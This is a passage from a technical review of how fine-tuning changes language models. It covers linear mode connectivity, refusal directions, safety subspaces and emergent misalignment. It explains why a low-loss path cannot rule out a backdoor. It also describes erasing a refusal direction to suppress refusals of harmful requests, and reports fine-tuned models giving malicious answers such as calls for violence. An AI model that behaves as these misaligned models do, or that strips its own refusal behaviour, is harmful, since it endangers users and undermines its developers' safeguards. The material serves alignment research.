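For example, take a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by a and then by b. Its task is to return the input unchanged, so any weights with ab = 1 are a perfect solution. For the input 1, the loss is (ab − 1)². The midpoint between the solutions (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) is (1.5, 0.75), where ab is 1.125 and the loss is about 0.016. The loss is no higher anywhere else on the line between them, so the barrier is small. The midpoint between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) is (0, 0), where the network outputs 0 and the loss is 1. This barrier is large, even though the two solutions compute the same function.

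Larger networks have many such symmetries. A layer with 512 hidden units works equally well with its units in any order, as long as the next layer's weights match. Two networks trained from different random starting points generally end up with different orders, so averaging their weights mixes units with unrelated functions. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, note that there is often a severe loss barrier at the midpoint between independently trained networks. Linear connectivity usually requires either reordering the units of one network to match the other or giving both the same early training.

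Frankle and colleagues (2020) ran the experiment behind the second condition. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how they trained a network for a short time, made two copies and finished training each separately on the same task. If they made the copies late enough, the loss stayed low along the straight line between the finished networks, probably because the shared training had already settled which unit does what. Fine-tuning begins long after that point, so two fine-tunes of one pretrained model start with their units in matching roles.

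Long training can create a barrier even between models that share a starting point. Baumann and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on maths for up to 20,000 steps and found no pronounced barrier between the start and any checkpoint. They then blended Qwen2.5-7B with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a descendant trained on about 5.5 trillion further tokens. The original solved 63.4% of a set of programming problems and the descendant 68.8%, but a blend of 60% original and 40% descendant solved only 18.2%. The blend averaged 43.8% on general tests, compared with 68.8% for the original and 65.1% for the descendant.

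### Blending features instead of losses

Linear mode connectivity compares models on one task at which they are about equally good. Models fine-tuned on different tasks usually fail this condition, because each is good at its own task and worse at the other's. Zhou, Chen and colleagues therefore looked at the activations, or features, inside the models. They call two models cross-task linear if, at every layer ℓ,

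features_ℓ(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) ≈ α·features_ℓ(θ₁) + (1 − α)·features_ℓ(θ₂)

so that blending the weights has nearly the same effect as running both models and blending their features. They tested this on pairs of image models that shared a pretrained starting point. One set had learned to recognize handwritten digits at different angles, and another had learned different groups of objects. The features of the blended model closely matched the blend of features in both direction and length, even where the two models' own features differed. They report similar results for larger image and text models.

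This predicts what the blended model computes at each layer, which a low loss cannot do. It also links adding task vectors in weight space to adding their effects in the activations. The prediction is approximate, and its error grows with the distance between the models and with how sharply the features curve along the line.

Cross-task linearity is compatible with the finding by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues that CLIP is not linear enough for its tangent approximation to work. The tangent approximation extrapolates from the slope at the pretrained model, whereas cross-task linearity interpolates between two fine-tuned models whose features are already known, which is generally easier. The two findings also rest on different tests, and features can point in nearly the same direction but still differ enough to change some answers.

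Neither property makes fine-tuning low-dimensional. A model whose features are Mθ, where M is a fixed matrix of full rank, is perfectly cross-task linear, since blending any two settings of θ blends their features exactly. Yet fine-tuning can move its features in every available direction. Dimension depends on how many independent directions the changes span, and linearity along each line does not limit that number.

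### Models that rely on different cues

Linear connectivity also may not mean that two models solve a task in the same way. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied this link by adding a 3×3 box to images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The box's position depended on the class. A network trained on these images learned to rely on the box, while one trained on the plain images had to recognize the object. Both could perform well on images with the box. Curved paths of low loss connected the two networks, but straight ones did not, even after the researchers reordered the units.

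From this and similar results, Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models are not linearly connected, after allowing for symmetries, they rely on different features of the input. The converse, which would be more useful to an inspector, is false, because models that rely on different features can still be linearly connected. Suppose two features always agree in the training data, which consist of the input (1, 1) with correct output 1 and the input (−1, −1) with correct output −1. One linear model uses only the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and another uses only the second, with weights (0, 1). Every blend of the two, with weights (1 − t, t), answers both training examples correctly, so the barrier is exactly zero. On the input (1, −1), however, the first model outputs 1 and the second outputs −1. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge this exception for linear models and suggest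 that connected models can differ when their cues are similarly complex.

Their experiments on fine-tuning show how easily a mechanism can survive. They took networks that relied on the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, the networks usually stayed linearly connected to their starting points and went on responding to the box. In one such test, the starting network had seen the box in 60% of its training images, and fine-tuning used 2,500 clean ones. They compared ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate with a method that deliberately pushes the network across a loss barrier and penalizes differences between its features for images with and without the box:

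| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning across a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |

On images without a box, the ordinary network scores slightly higher than the repaired one. Its reliance on the box shows up only on images that contain one, where its accuracy rises sharply if the box is in the right place and falls sharply if the box is in a random place.

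### Why a flat line can hide a backdoor

A backdoor trigger is like a box that almost never appears in the test data. Consider the line from a clean model to a backdoored one, and suppose one input in a million contains the trigger. Measured against the correct response, the loss on those inputs climbs from 1 at the clean end to 15 at the backdoored end, while the loss on all other inputs stays the same. The average loss rises by

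14 / 1,000,000 = 0.000014

which is far too small to notice in an ordinary evaluation. If the test set contains no triggers, the average does not change at all.

A low-loss line to a trusted model is therefore no evidence that a backdoor is absent. A backdoored model fine-tuned from the trusted one would often be linearly connected to it anyway, because of the shared start. A loss barrier would not prove that anything is wrong either, since the Qwen coding model has a large one after only ordinary training, though much more of it. An inspector could see the backdoor along the line only by measuring the loss on inputs that contain the trigger, and anyone who had those inputs could test the model on them directly.

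## Harmful behavior as directions in a model's activations

Researchers who have inputs that bring out a behavior can also study the model's activations while it runs. They have done this in particular for refusal of harmful requests and for the broad misbehavior called emergent misalignment. In both cases, they found directions in which changing the activations strengthens or weakens the behavior. This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can act through few directions, and it is compatible with high-rank weight updates. But in the most detailed experiments on emergent misalignment so far, removing a direction from the activations prevented the misbehavior, while removing it from the weights had almost no effect.

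### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest way to find an activation direction is to subtract averages. To get a direction for sarcasm, for example, a researcher runs the model on a set of sarcastic texts and a set of plain ones, records the activation vector a at one layer for each text, and computes

r = (average of a over the sarcastic texts) − (average of a over the plain texts)

Random variation between texts mostly cancels out, leaving the systematic differences, including unintended ones. If the sarcastic texts also happen to be shorter, r is partly a direction for length.

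If r·a, with r scaled to length 1, is higher on new sarcastic texts than on new plain ones, the direction correlates with sarcasm, but the model may not use it for anything. Testing whether it does requires changing the activations while the model runs. If erasing the direction, so that r·a is always zero, stops the sarcasm, the direction is necessary. If adding a multiple of r to the activations, which is called steering, makes the model sarcastic when it otherwise wouldn't be, the direction is sufficient. Both experiments need a comparison with random directions, because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model.

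A direction can pass one of these tests and fail the other. If either of two directions can trigger sarcasm, adding one is enough to produce it, but erasing one may not stop it because the other remains. Erasing a direction that all coherent writing depends on would also stop the sarcasm, so a convincing test of necessity checks that other abilities survive.

### How a high-rank update can act through one direction

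Activation vectors are far from random. They often have a large component that nearly all inputs share, and an update responds to that component every time. Suppose a weight update has 4,001 singular values, all equal to 1, so that its stable rank is 4,001 and no direction stands out. Suppose also that every input has a component of 50 along the first input direction, v₁, and a component of either 0.5 or −0.5, at random, along each of the other 4,000. The update then shifts every output by 50 along u₁ and by 0.5 one way or the other along each remaining direction. The squared size of the shift is

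50² + 4,000 × 0.5² = 2,500 + 1,000

so 71% of it lies along u₁, although u₁ accounts for only 1/4,001 of the squared size of the update. The rest changes from input to input and averages out to nothing. A later layer that responds to u₁ receives a strong, constant signal, while one that responds to any other direction receives almost none.

Gröger and colleagues found that one constant vector per layer could replace a LoRA on many tasks, which is consistent with this view. The example also shows that subtracting averages works so well on fine-tuned models because it isolates the part of the change that all inputs share. The method can miss changes that point in different directions on different inputs.

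### Refusal: one direction, then several

Developers fine-tune chat models to refuse harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests when erased and caused refusals of harmless ones when added. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

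Arditi and colleagues showed that a single direction is enough to control refusal. They chose the most effective of many candidate directions, taken from many layers and token positions, so their experiment does not rule out that other directions matter too, although the paper's title suggests that none do.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for more by optimizing directions for their effect on refusal instead of subtracting averages. They found whole cones of them. A cone is the set of all combinations

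λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0

where the vectors b are perpendicular to one another. The coefficients cannot be negative because reversing a direction could reverse its effect. Every model they tested had cones of up to five dimensions in which the directions affected refusal, but the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as they added dimensions. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family seemed to support cones of more dimensions than smaller ones. This may be because their activation vectors are longer lists of numbers (5,120 in the 14B model, 1,536 in the 1.5B model) and have room for more distinct directions.

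Five perpendicular directions are not necessarily five separate mechanisms. Erasing one direction from an activation vector leaves the components along perpendicular directions unchanged at that layer, but it can change them in later layers. Suppose a vector has components 3 and 1 along two perpendicular directions, and the next layer adds the first component to the second. The second component becomes 4, but if the first direction is erased beforehand, it stays at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues found that erasing one refusal direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers.

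They therefore searched for directions that don't affect each other's strength at any layer. They found several in each model, though each new one had less effect on refusal than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, intervening on several together had more effect than intervening on one, as expected if the directions act through separate mechanisms. But they optimized all the directions toward the same target responses, which may have limited how different the directions could be.

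Models also refuse for different reasons, such as safety, a missing ability or an unclear request. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds that each has its own direction, with the safety-related ones closer to one another than to the rest. But steering along any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that all kinds of refusal share a core set of features, while other features shape how the model words each kind. A single direction can therefore control refusal well without capturing how its kinds differ.

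### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Some proposed defenses assume that safety training occupies a subspace (a small set of directions and their combinations) that later fine-tuning could avoid. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested this in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the strongest singular directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either maths problems or harmful answers and measured how much of each update lay in the subspace. Both kinds of update overlapped with it about as much as with a random subspace of the same size.

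Ponkshe and colleagues did find, however, that the part of an update that lay in the alignment directions affected behavior more than the part in random directions. Because this held for both maths and harm, they conclude that the model is generally sensitive to these directions, which have no particular link to safety.

The paper's own figures suggest a weak link between the alignment directions and harmfulness in some models. In Llama-2-7B, the strongest half of these directions preserved 52% of the rise in harmfulness from harmful fine-tuning, compared with 21% for a random half. It preserved about 60% of the gain in maths, compared with about 50% for a random half. The two smaller Qwen models show the same tendency. But the link is too weak to be much use as a filter. When 20% of the training data was harmful and the rest was maths, removing the alignment directions from the update reduced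 both harmfulness and maths ability.

Ponkshe and colleagues also found that the directions in which activations varied most overlapped heavily between harmful prompts and maths problems, sometimes more than between two sets of harmful prompts. They take this as evidence that safety is not linearly separable, but the overlap is not enough to show that. Two clusters of points lying side by side in a plane span the same two directions, so those directions overlap completely, yet a straight line can still separate the clusters. Subtracting one cluster's average from the other's would give the line's orientation.

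Ponkshe and colleagues say their results are compatible with those of Arditi and colleagues. A direction can control refusal in one particular model without belonging to a subspace that handles only safety and stays the same through further training. Only if such a subspace existed would a developer be able to protect safety by keeping further training from changing certain directions.

### Emergent misalignment

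Developers add refusal on purpose, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered a harmful behavior, emergent misalignment, that nobody had trained for. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions answers that recommended violence as a way to make quick money and others that called for eradicating humanity. Researchers have since produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and many other kinds of data, in some cases with only a rank-1 LoRA.

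How often emergent misalignment appears depends on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) quotes Betley and colleagues' rates as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training requests presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain the broad change. The apparent intentions of whoever wrote the code seem to matter more.

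### Features for misaligned characters

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) traced the effect inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder. This auxiliary network rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. It learned its 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text.

Wang and colleagues ran the original GPT-4o and the misaligned models on 44 test questions, ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen, and steered with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that controlled misalignment best. Adding any of these to the original model made it misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better. The most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is normally active on the speech of morally questionable characters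 and on prompts that tell a model to play a persona without rules. Several others respond to sarcasm.

One explanation for why fine-tuning on bad advice makes a model broadly misaligned is that pretraining taught it to imitate many characters, including bad ones. On this account, fine-tuning strengthens the bad characters because they make bad advice more probable, and their other behaviors become more likely too. Results from reinforcement learning support this explanation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when a grader rewarded it for wrong answers in a single domain. Because rewards carry so little information, such a broad change is easier to explain if the model had already learned most of the behavior.

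Wang and colleagues found that the ten effective features were much more similar to one another than random features are, but they were not equivalent and had different effects. The toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often without making it less accurate, whereas a sarcasm feature caused factual errors. Fine-tuned models also differed in which kinds of misbehavior they showed, and no model's pattern matched that of any single feature. Domingues and colleagues found similar variety when they measured eight kinds of misbehavior in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehavior could misbehave in quite different ways. Emergent misalignment may therefore look one-dimensional partly because it is measured with a single number.

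Fine-tuning also weakens some features. OpenAI's follow-up post, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that became weaker after training on bad advice. Restoring the feature that had weakened most, which is normally active at the start of the assistant's answer, reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. However, suppressing these features in the original model often caused little misalignment. They seem to protect against misalignment without driving it, so a complete account needs at least two kinds of direction, those that drive misalignment and those that protect against it.

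*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports comparable features in four open-weight models, so the main result does not depend on GPT-4o. Steering with one feature at a time produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models almost back to their original rates.

### Why training finds the general solution

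*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming generally misaligned. The researchers trained such a model by adding a KL-divergence loss, which penalizes drift from the original model's predictions. Without this penalty, fine-tuning produced general misalignment instead, and different harmful datasets led to the same activation direction for it.

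Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions and found that the general one has a lower training loss and is more robust to perturbations. It also influences the model's predictions for pretraining text more, which suggests that pretraining had already connected it to much of what the model does.

A simplified model helps to explain the difference. Suppose that shifting the activations along a direction r makes advice worse on every topic. The general solution adds the same shift to every input:

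a → a + c·r

The narrow solution must also recognize the topic:

a → a + c·g(a)·r

where g(a) is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. If the training data are all medical, both solutions fit them equally well as long as g is exactly 1 throughout. Nothing in the loss rewards the model for making g zero elsewhere. And if g falls to 0.8 on some medical questions, the narrow solution loses a fifth of its shift there and the training loss rises. A small disturbance to the weights can damage r in both solutions, but it can damage g only in the narrow one. The KL penalty changes this balance because it makes a shift on other topics costly.

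If training leaves out g, the activations should move in similar ways on training questions and on unrelated ones. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found moderate to high overlap between these movements. They also tried different learning-rate schedules to look for a narrower solution, but found no strong run that was better aligned on general questions at the same or lower training loss.

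Separately fine-tuned models may even use the same components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three LoRAs for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They ranked 368 attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by how much each one pushed the activations towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. They then replaced the output of each model's top five with what the original model's heads would have produced on the same text:

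| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing five selected heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The rates come from only nine questions, with 16 answers each, but the effect is large in two of the three models. A substantial rate remains in the medical model, so the five heads are not the whole mechanism.

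### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Most of this evidence comes from comparing misaligned models with their originals. These comparisons don't show whether fine-tuning creates the misalignment direction or uses one that already exists. Nadaf tested this by extracting directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning.

The model first answered a question under a neutral instruction. Nadaf then fed the same answer back to it under two system prompts, one describing the writer as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious. Because the answer was identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description. Twelve questions and 24 layers gave 288 difference vectors for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. Nadaf used the four strongest singular directions of each set as that domain's persona subspace.

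To compare two such subspaces, Nadaf used the four angles θ between them:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average over the six pairs of domains was 0.513, about the same as if two of the four directions were identical and the other two were unrelated. For random subspaces in the model's 5,120-dimensional activations, the expected overlap is 4/5,120, or 0.00078.

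The measured overlap is 657 times the chance level, but this is weak evidence that the persona subspace is distinct, because activation differences of many kinds evidently share directions. Contrasts in writing style, such as formal against casual, gave an overlap of 0.801 between domains, and contrasts in topic gave 0.455. Comparing the persona subspace with the style and topic subspaces gives better evidence. After combining the domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each type of contrast, Nadaf found that persona overlapped with style by only 0.182 and with topic by 0.097.

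The next step was to intervene. Nadaf fine-tuned the model on harmful advice while projecting the subspace out of the activations, which means subtracting whatever part of each activation vector lay in it. Other experiments added the subspace to the original model, removed it after training, or projected it out of the weight gradient, the list of changes that each training step is about to make to the weights:

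| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% with no removal, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Addition to the original model's activations | up to 45.4% | no misalignment with a random vector |
| Removal from activations after training | reduced by 36% | no reduction with a random subspace |
| Removal from the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% with no removal |

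Misalignment rose with the amount added, from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and then 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. At the largest of these amounts, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one.

Removing the subspace was much more effective during training than afterwards. This could mean that a model that has learned the misaligned behavior has other ways to express it, or that the later intervention was too weak. An earlier study by Soligo and colleagues, as Nadaf describes it, supports the second possibility. It used a direction obtained from a misaligned model, and erasing that direction at every layer after training reduced misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Erasing it at one layer reduced misalignment only to 4%.

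Different fine-tunes also shifted the activations in nearly the same way. Nadaf measured a similarity of 0.90 between the shifts in three published models, trained separately on medical, financial and sports data, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

### What the projection removed

The projection that prevented broad misalignment also prevented the model from learning to give the bad advice it was trained on. The share of answers that showed the trained behavior fell from 90.2% to zero. Emergent misalignment is the spread of a narrowly trained behavior to other contexts, so preventing the model from learning that behavior at all is a much less interesting result than stopping only the spread. Nadaf suggests that giving reckless advice may itself be part of the persona, in which case the projection could not remove the broad misalignment without also removing the bad advice. The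 projection may also have left the model unable to represent a bad character of any kind. Nadaf's test of whether a model can portray a bad author on request could have distinguished these possibilities, but Nadaf did not run it on this model.

The random subspace is also a weaker control than it appears. It had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but Nadaf did not match how much of the activations each one carried. Removing four heavily used directions could disrupt training more than removing four that the model hardly uses. The persona subspace also lay partly along a direction associated with the model's normal assistant role (average cosine similarity 0.565). Nadaf addressed this second problem by repeating the experiment without the shared part, and misalignment was again 0.0%.

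All the experiments used one instruction-tuned model and LoRA fine-tuning. They show that the subspace existed before the harmful training, but not whether it came from pretraining or the developer's own fine-tuning. They also didn't reproduce the difference between training on insecure code and training on the same code with an educational framing, which first made emergent misalignment striking. After Nadaf trained the model on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the versions trained with the educational framing.

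A difference in the expected direction appeared only in the first training step. Nadaf measured how much that step raised the probability of misaligned answers relative to aligned ones. Insecure code raised it only about 7% more than the educational version did, and harmless chat data raised it more than either. So the subspace experiments are strong evidence about which subspace broad misalignment depends on in this model, but weaker evidence about why some data bring it out and other data do not.

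### Why weight edits can miss an activation direction

Locating a behavior in a model's activations does not guarantee that it can be removed from the weights. Arditi and colleagues showed that, for refusal, a change to the weights can exactly reproduce their change to the activations, but Nadaf's attempts to carry the activation result for emergent misalignment over to the weights failed.

The reason may be that weight updates can affect a direction without writing to it. Projecting the persona subspace out of the weight gradient stops updates from writing to that subspace, but a matrix's original weights still pass on changes that fine-tuning made in earlier layers. Suppose the original matrix turns each unit of some direction s into three units of the persona direction. If fine-tuning makes an earlier layer write two units of s, the matrix will output six units of the persona direction,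 even though no update wrote to it. Projecting the subspace out of the activations removes those six units whatever their source.

The earlier study by Soligo and colleagues contains an example of such an indirect route. According to Nadaf, the direction that a rank-1 adapter wrote had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the activation direction for misalignment, but the similarity of the changes it caused in later layers rose to 0.42 by layer 40. Someone who searched the weight update for the misalignment direction would have found almost no trace of it, even though the update had only one direction.

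Nadaf also tried three edits to the weights of models after training:

- One tried to separate the general tendency to misbehave from the ability to portray a bad author. Removing what should have been the tendency alone reduced the ability at least as much.
- Another subtracted the persona component from the weight update. That component made up only 0.3% of the update, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.
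- The last one stopped certain weights from writing to the subspace directly. Adding the persona direction to the activations brought the misalignment back at the same dose as before the edit, and about 97% of the persona subspace had re-formed inside the region that the edit was supposed to have cleared.

These failures are not fully independent, because all three edits translated the activation subspace into weights in the same way. Nadaf also identified a set of directions in which the misaligned models' weight updates are concentrated, but did not try editing those directions after training. The three tests measured the relative probability of prepared answers and did not check what the edited models would write.

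Keeping fine-tuning out of that second set of directions from the start lowered the relative probability of misaligned answers by 0.54 units, compared with 0.15 for random directions. But this effect narrowly missed significance under Nadaf's stricter test (p = 0.052), and the restriction also sharply reduced the model's ability to portray a bad author.

Discouraging a direction during training is risky because the model may learn the behavior another way. Nadaf cites Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who found that a penalty on misalignment features suppressed misaligned behavior at first, but that it returned during a second pass through the data. Nadaf also cites Drake and Eberstadt, who steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from the misalignment direction throughout fine-tuning and found that misalignment rose from 24% to 51%.

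Ordinary further training works better than any of these edits, at least at reducing visible misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on good data for only 35 steps. Secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But the health advice did not fully undo the effect of the insecure code. After more training, the model retrained only on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

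## Whether limiting rank itself changes what is learned

Much of the evidence that emergent misalignment is mediated by a few directions comes from models trained with LoRA, whose weight updates have low rank whatever the data. The behavior might look low-rank only because low-rank training makes models more likely to become misaligned. In the most direct test so far, a LoRA trained on insecure code made a 32-billion-parameter model misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same code had almost no effect on alignment. But full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made the same model far more misaligned, so broad misalignment does not require a low-rank update. Whether low rank makes misalignment more likely is less clear, because the evidence comes only from insecure code and the results conflict on which ranks produce the most misalignment.

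### Insecure code at different ranks

In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the 6,000 pieces of insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used to discover emergent misalignment. The code contains flaws, such as openings for database attacks, that its comments don't acknowledge. All runs used the same data, prompt format and starting weights, but differed in training method or rank. As a control, Drake and Eberstadt trained matching models on secure answers to the same coding requests.

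They then asked each model eight questions unrelated to code, 100 times each. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. In the main comparison, with four training runs per method, 3.41% of answers were misaligned after rank-32 LoRA and 0.34% after full fine-tuning. For the base version of the model, which has had no instruction training, the rates were 1.84% and 0.06%. The rate after full fine-tuning stayed low when they varied the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, with at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers misaligned in any setting.

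A separate experiment varied the rank, with one training run at each:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, coherent prose only | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% |

The middle column is a check on a side effect of training. Models fine-tuned on code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which lowers the share of misaligned answers without improving the model's behavior. Among prose answers alone, misalignment still falls by a factor of five between rank 1 and rank 64, compared with a factor of eight among all answers.

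That drop is much too large for chance variation in a sample of 800 answers to explain, but with only one run per rank, there is no way to estimate how much the result varies between runs. Rank 32 gave 5.1% here and 3.41% in the main comparison, so the order of neighboring ranks is uncertain.

### Movement along the persona direction

Drake and Eberstadt also measured whether fine-tuning moved the model's activations towards the persona direction, which is associated with misaligned answers. They took the cosine between this direction and the average shift in activations on a fixed set of prompts. The cosine was +0.17 for the rank-1 LoRA, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, against about zero for random directions. The squared cosine is the share of the shift's squared length that lies along the persona direction. At rank 1 this is about 3%, so even the most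 misaligned model moved mostly in other directions.

Full fine-tuning on secure code, the control, moved the model away from the persona by nearly the same amount as full fine-tuning on insecure code, with mean cosines of −0.065 and −0.073. The negative value for insecure code therefore does not mean that the model learned from that data to avoid the persona. The model moved towards the persona only with LoRA, and only that movement depended on the data.

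The weight updates show a similar contrast. The LoRA update for insecure code lay along the persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning and 1.7 times for a LoRA trained on secure code. The overlap expected by chance is very small in a space of 5,120 dimensions, so even at 3.7 times that level, nearly all of the update lay in other directions. The comparison also favors LoRA, because Drake and Eberstadt derived the persona direction from misaligned LoRA models. They could not derive one from full fine-tuning on insecure code because it produced too few misaligned answers.

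### Medical advice, smaller models and GPT-4o

The contrast between the methods disappears with other data. After full fine-tuning on about 7,000 pieces of bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-32B gave misaligned answers 22% of the time, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt did not train a LoRA on the medical data, but Nadaf measured a similar rate, 27.7%, in a 14B model after LoRA training on harmful advice.

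Drake and Eberstadt tested how many directions in the weights the medical misbehavior needs by keeping only the strongest singular directions of the full update. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more, up to 256 per matrix, then leveled off near the full update's rate. They conclude that the behavior is spread over many directions. But truncation also shrinks the update, so part of the rise may come from restoring its size.

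This high-rank update still acts largely through one activation direction. When Drake and Eberstadt erased the medical model's own persona direction in a band of layers, misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while erasing a random direction made no difference. Erasing the direction they had found in the code-trained LoRA models did not remove the behavior, so someone checking only for that direction would have missed the misalignment in this model.

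They tried the same truncation on the full update for insecure code, to check whether it contained a misaligned low-rank part masked by the rest of the update. The result was inconclusive, because misalignment never rose above 1.5% and rose just as much for secure code. The activations give clearer evidence against a masked part, since the truncated update moved the model away from the persona at every rank, including rank 1.

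Low rank is not sufficient for misalignment either. In the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2% at every rank and did not peak at low ranks. Full fine-tuning does not reliably prevent misalignment, even for insecure code. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Wang and colleagues used full fine-tuning throughout, and their GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code.

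### Is the persona the cheapest solution?

Drake and Eberstadt attribute their results to differences in capacity. A model can reduce its loss on insecure code by learning a dedicated solution that recognizes coding requests and inserts flaws. It can also shift towards a character who would write such code, which takes less new learning because the character already exists in the model. They argue that a low-rank adapter shifts the model towards the character because it has too little capacity to learn the dedicated solution easily. In their account, full fine-tuning has enough capacity, and once it has learned the dedicated solution, the character no longer helps reduce the loss.

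Bad medical advice fits this account only with an added assumption. Drake and Eberstadt propose that harmful advice is already close to general misbehavior, so a model that learns to give it becomes broadly misaligned at any capacity, whereas insecure code is further away. They suggest that code may be closer in GPT-4o. But they could not measure the distance in GPT-4o, and their direct measure in Qwen barely separated medical advice from code. Until someone can measure distance before training, the account can fit the results from almost any combination of model, data and method.

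There is good evidence that the persona exists before harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf, for example, extracted it from a model with no such fine-tuning. There is also some evidence that moving towards the persona lowers the training loss. Drake and Eberstadt measured how fast the loss changes as the original model's activations are pushed in that direction. The slope was −0.52 on insecure code and about zero for a random direction. However, it was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the benefit does not depend on the code being insecure. LoRA training on secure code also did not move the model towards the persona.

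A better result for the account comes from measuring the same slope after full fine-tuning:

| Training data | Size of slope | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports advice | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The two columns rise together, as expected if models become misaligned on datasets where the persona helps with the task. The order doesn't follow how openly harmful the data are, since the sports advice was rated the most openly harmful. But four datasets would fall in the expected order by chance one time in 24, and each row comes from a single run per model.

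The weakest premise is that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity for a dedicated solution. A rank-1 LoRA on every linear layer of Qwen2.5-32B has about 8 million parameters. At the 2 bits per parameter that Thinking Machines assumed, it could store about 2,800 bits for each of the 6,000 training examples, which is probably more than most of them contain. So if the adapter lacks anything, it is more likely to lack directions than storage.

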